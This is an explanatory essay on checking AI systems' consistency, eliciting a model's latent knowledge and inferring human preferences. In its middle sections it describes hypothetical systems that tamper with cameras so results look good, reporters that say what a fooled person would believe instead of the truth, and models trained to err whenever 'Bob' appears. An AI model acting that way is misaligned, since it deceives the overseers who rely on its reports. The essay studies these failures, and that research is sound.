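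Consistency checks can still find errors in systems that far outperform people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, the chess program, on pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating the board doesn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Leela's evaluations of such boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In one game, it estimated a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then lowered its estimate to 0% after the move was played. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

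The same method works where people dispute the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. We can tell that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing who deserves bail.

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

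In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent language models on questions with known answers, which allowed consistency and accuracy to be measured separately. Potash asked each model for related probabilities in separate conversations, then compared its direct answer for one of them with the answer implied by the others. For example, suppose a model says that a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and that a claim from that source has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. Those answers imply that the claim has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, chance of being true.

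The two differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but five other models were less consistent. Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, which separates random from persistent inconsistency much as the double-pass method separates random from systematic error. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but a large part of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings.

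In every model, the more inconsistent answers were also less accurate. When the gap between the two answers was large, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as big as when the gap was very small. A developer can use inconsistency to decide which answers to distrust. But the answers with a very small gap were still off by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points on average (for probabilities near 50%), and the check would not have flagged them.

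Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link across 15 models that forecast share prices, with the more consistent models generally being more accurate. However, the models' accuracy varied little, while the profit that a bettor could guarantee from a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake. Consistency also depended on the prompt. Irrelevant details could make a model's forecasts ten times as inconsistent, and a real news headline about the company also made them less consistent.

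These correlations could weaken if developers trained models to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes three of their ten checks. They also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. It improved consistency on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Training for accuracy had mixed effects on consistency in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). Training a small model to forecast better reduced the profit available from its contradictions by 15%, but the model got worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%.

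Newer methods try to improve results on one consistency check without worsening them on another. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty based on the general conditions for coherent probabilities instead of a few selected checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) aims to make related forecasts consistent without making them less accurate. Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would not correct a forecaster who expects every share price to rise by 150%, because those forecasts can be consistent with each other.

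### Getting a model to report what it knows

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers say that such a model "knows" something it does not report, and they call the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge."

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A second program uses the predictions to search for actions whose results will look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever has happened. In their main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The model might represent the theft internally to predict the sensor readings correctly, but a person watching the video would still see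 a diamond.

The developers therefore train another program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the model's internal activity. Training could produce a direct translator, which gives the answer that the internal activity supports, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

Suppose the developers have 10,000 training cases, and people judged all of them correctly. If the model's own information is also correct, both reporters score 100%, so the scores give no reason to prefer the direct translator. Now suppose thieves fooled the people in 100 of the cases. The human simulator still scores 100%, but the direct translator scores 99%, so training favours the wrong reporter. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments could likewise learn either the truth or their supervisors' answers,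 and they learned some of each.

A hospital could often use biopsies to tell a program that reports tumours from one that reports what radiologists would believe. The problem is hardest when no such test exists and the system searches for results that look good, because the search may lead it to cases that people misjudge.

### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues examined a series of remedies and looked for a possible case where each would fail. One remedy is to give the people who judge the training cases more cameras or AI assistants, so that they would notice more thefts and could correct a reporter that imitates a poorly informed person. But a reporter that imitates a well-informed person would pass, and it would still be wrong about any theft that person would miss.

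Another idea is to reward simplicity, since a program that imitates a person seems complicated. But the model might represent the world in terms so unlike human concepts that translating them requires an even more complicated program. A penalty on computing time fails similarly, because the translation might also take longer than the imitation. These problems are hypothetical, but Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the network represented the world.

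Consistency might help to locate the truth inside a model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe on a language model's internal activity. The probe gives a statement the probability p and the opposite statement the probability q, and training minimises

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first part of the probe's training objective penalises contradictions. The second part rules out a probe that always answers 50%, which would never contradict itself. No one has to supply correct answers, so human errors cannot enter through the labels.

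A false belief can also satisfy this formula. Someone fooled by a photograph gives "the diamond is there" a probability of 1 and "the diamond is gone" a probability of 0, so the penalty is zero. The true answer reverses these probabilities, and its penalty is also zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that features unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the formula too. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the probe tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

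Probes have done better when researchers had some correct answers to train them on. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The result on harder questions is encouraging because a developer would want to train a probe on questions that people can answer and use it on questions they can't. However, the researchers had trained an artificial error into these models. A model that had learned to imitate people throughout training might not separate what people believe from what is true as clearly.

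Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) returned to consistency in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a set of labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. The method relies on the model already having a clear concept of what the developer wants to know. The model may have a clear concept of truth, but it may also have one of what people would say, and labels based on that concept could be just as consistent and predictable.

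*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* addresses the human simulator more directly by describing the evaluator to the model during training. It varies how much information the evaluators have, in the hope that the model will learn how answers change as oversight improves and extend that pattern to an ideal evaluator. Suppose the descriptions cover people with one, two and three cameras. The model could learn to give the true answer when the evaluator is ideal, or to answer as if that evaluator just had a hundred cameras. The two patterns give different answers only if some tampering fools every camera, and the training data contain no correct label for such a case.

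*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is pessimistic about a general solution. To meet its high standard, a training strategy must produce a capable agent that accurately reports its beliefs, including those about things its developers cannot observe. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather after receiving reports that give the rainfall and temperature but not whether the sun was shining. The AI may be able to infer whether it was, but the developers' feedback cannot directly reflect this. An AI that reports its own best guess can therefore receive the same feedback as one that reports what the developers would guess.

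A result showing that no method works on every possible AI system leaves open whether some method works on the systems developers build. Experiments like those of Mallen and Wen test this, but only on tasks whose answers the researchers know.

### When nobody has defined the right answer

The diamond is either in the vault or not, even if nobody can find out which. It is less clear what the right answer would be for preferences. In a vision experiment, the researcher decides what counts as correct and knows which images contain the target. Because someone knows which films show a tumour, signal detection theory can separate a doctor's skill from the doctor's view of which errors are worse. If a person plans to lose weight and then eats cake, there is no record of the right answer to show whether the plan or eating the cake was the mistake.

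Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each option, and a planner, which turns those values into choices. An observer sees only the choices, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same choices.

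Suppose someone picks between cake and salad according to the formula

P(cake) = exp(β × R(cake)) / (exp(β × R(cake)) + exp(β × R(salad)))

Here β describes the planner. If β is positive, the person tends to choose what they value more, and if it is negative, they tend to choose what they value less.

| | Value of cake | Value of salad | β | Probability of choosing cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational person who likes cake | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
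| Anti-rational person who dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | −2 | 88% |

The two people's choices match because the formula uses only the product of β and R, and the two minus signs cancel. This holds for every choice they could face, so more observations would not tell them apart. A third person might value cake and salad equally but choose cake 88% of the time from habit. To help, an AI assistant should serve cake to the first person, hide it from the second and leave the third alone.

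The anti-rational description sounds absurd, but it only adds two minus signs to the rational one, so scientists' common practice of preferring simpler explanations gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that there are always descriptions that get a person's values completely wrong but are nearly as simple as the simplest one that fits the person's choices. A realistic description, with separate biases for temptation, forgetfulness and much else, is probably more complicated than these wrong ones. An observer therefore has to assume something that the choices don't show, for example that people's calm judgements reveal more about their values than what they do when hungry.

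### Assuming particular biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make such assumptions explicit. Their program considers that a person may have false beliefs or may give too much weight to immediate rewards, and it estimates the person's values and biases together. It represents the second bias with hyperbolic discounting, which in a simple form is

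present value = reward / (1 + delay)

Suppose a meal at a café is worth 10 to someone and a doughnut is worth 6. At home, the doughnut shop is 4 minutes away and the café is 6 minutes away. The doughnut's present value is 6/5, or 1.2, and the meal's is 10/7, or about 1.4, so the person sets out for the café. When the person passes the doughnut shop on the way, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still 2 minutes away, is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so the person buys the doughnut.

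An observer who assumes that people are rational would conclude that this person values doughnuts more. A program that allows for temptation could instead infer that the person may have given in to it. A nearer doughnut shop in the opposite direction would support that explanation, because someone who had wanted a doughnut from the start would probably have gone there. Evans and colleagues found that people who saw similar behaviour also attributed it to such biases.

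This approach doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers supplied the list of biases. The results depend on whether that list is right. Many programs that infer preferences assume that people choose the better option most of the time and otherwise make random mistakes. With enough observations, random mistakes average out. A mistake that someone repeats, such as buying a doughnut on every trip to the café, does not average out, and the program would assign more and more probability to the wrong preference.

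In *Human Irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) inferred the values of simulated people who planned badly in systematic ways. Treating the errors as random gave far worse estimates than modelling them correctly, and was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. With the right model, however, irrational behaviour could reveal more about a person's values than rational behaviour. For example, someone who takes a long detour to avoid the doughnut shop shows both that doughnuts tempt them and that they would rather not give in.

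Nobody has a complete model of human error, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that small biases, chosen to be as harmful as possible, can make an AI's estimate of a person's values arbitrarily wrong. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the estimate grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so a more accurate model leads to better estimates. When those conditions don't hold, an AI could predict nearly all of a person's choices and still be badly wrong about what the person wants.

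### Aligning to stated principles

If choices are such an uncertain guide, developers could ask people what principles they accept and train AI systems to follow those, as Rodemann and colleagues recommend. They classify alignment as empirical or prescriptive, and as happening before or after deployment, and they oppose only one of the four combinations.

| | Target comes from observed behaviour (empirical) | Target comes from axioms set beforehand (prescriptive) |
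|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Against | For |
| After deployment | For | For |

Training on people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers belongs in the top left, and a written "constitution" of rules for the model's behaviour in the top right. After deployment, developers can impose fixed rules on a model's outputs, or they can inspect how it reaches its decisions and correct whatever looks wrong to them. Rodemann and colleagues count the second approach as empirical. They treat the top left differently mainly because biases learned in training mix with everything else the model has learned and become hard to remove.

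Transitivity is a good example of a principle that can help when neither people nor measurements can settle the answer. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If they prefer C to A instead, a trader could charge them a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They would end up with the item they started with and less money. People generally accept transitivity when someone explains it, but they often violate it, especially when they face many options. An AI that copied those violations would reproduce people's confusion rather than their goals.

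One proposed remedy is to apply transitivity while collecting the preferences. After each answer, a program works out what follows from the answers so far and skips any question they already settle. This prevents cycles in the final ranking, but it also removes a consistency check. Suppose someone's true order is A, B, C. They mistakenly say that they prefer C to A, then correctly say that they prefer A to B. The program wrongly infers that they prefer C to B and skips that question. Their answer would have contradicted the earlier ones, and they could have found the mistake.

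Transitivity also doesn't determine what people should want. A reversed ranking is still transitive, so the anti-rational person who dislikes cake satisfies the axiom as well as the rational person who likes it. Axioms about the form of preferences can rule out some sets of choices as inconsistent, but identifying the right ones requires other assumptions.

Rodemann and colleagues support the use of principles with an experiment that compared two methods of choosing each next word in GPT2-XL, an early language model. A method called DoubleExp scored higher on resemblance to human writing (87 against 83 out of 100), while one called contrastive search scored higher on a measure based on two stated qualities, coherence and variety (90 against 82). Human evaluators preferred contrastive search, with 66% finding it more coherent and 59% finding it more fluent. The result shows that imitating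 what people write can be a poor way to produce what they like to read. But the evidence for the principle is that people preferred the outcome, which is an observation of human behaviour.

People also have to choose the principles, and they can choose badly. Someone could set a clear rule in advance, such as "report a tumour only if most radiologists would see one", and the machine would then repeat every error that radiologists share. Even a sensible rule such as "report what the biopsy would show" depends on someone knowing that biopsies are more reliable. For preferences, no equivalent of a biopsy exists to show that one principle is better than another.

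Disagreement makes the choice harder. Rodemann and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. They suggest that a prescriptive approach can avoid this problem by using information other than the rankings, such as how strongly people feel. This is an advantage, but someone has to decide whose strong feelings count and how to compare them.

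They also discuss the more radical view of giving up alignment with people altogether when the aim is scientific discovery. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had learned from them. But the rules of Go define a win, so the researchers had an accuracy target that did not depend on human play. Someone still has to choose a target for an AI that learns without human examples.

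Written principles have the advantage that people can read and challenge them before a developer uses them, whereas a bias learned from millions of comparisons may be hard to notice. People can also test a rule on difficult cases and revise it when it leads to an answer they reject on reflection. This process relies on human judgement throughout, so it won't correct a moral mistake that everyone shares and nobody has yet questioned.
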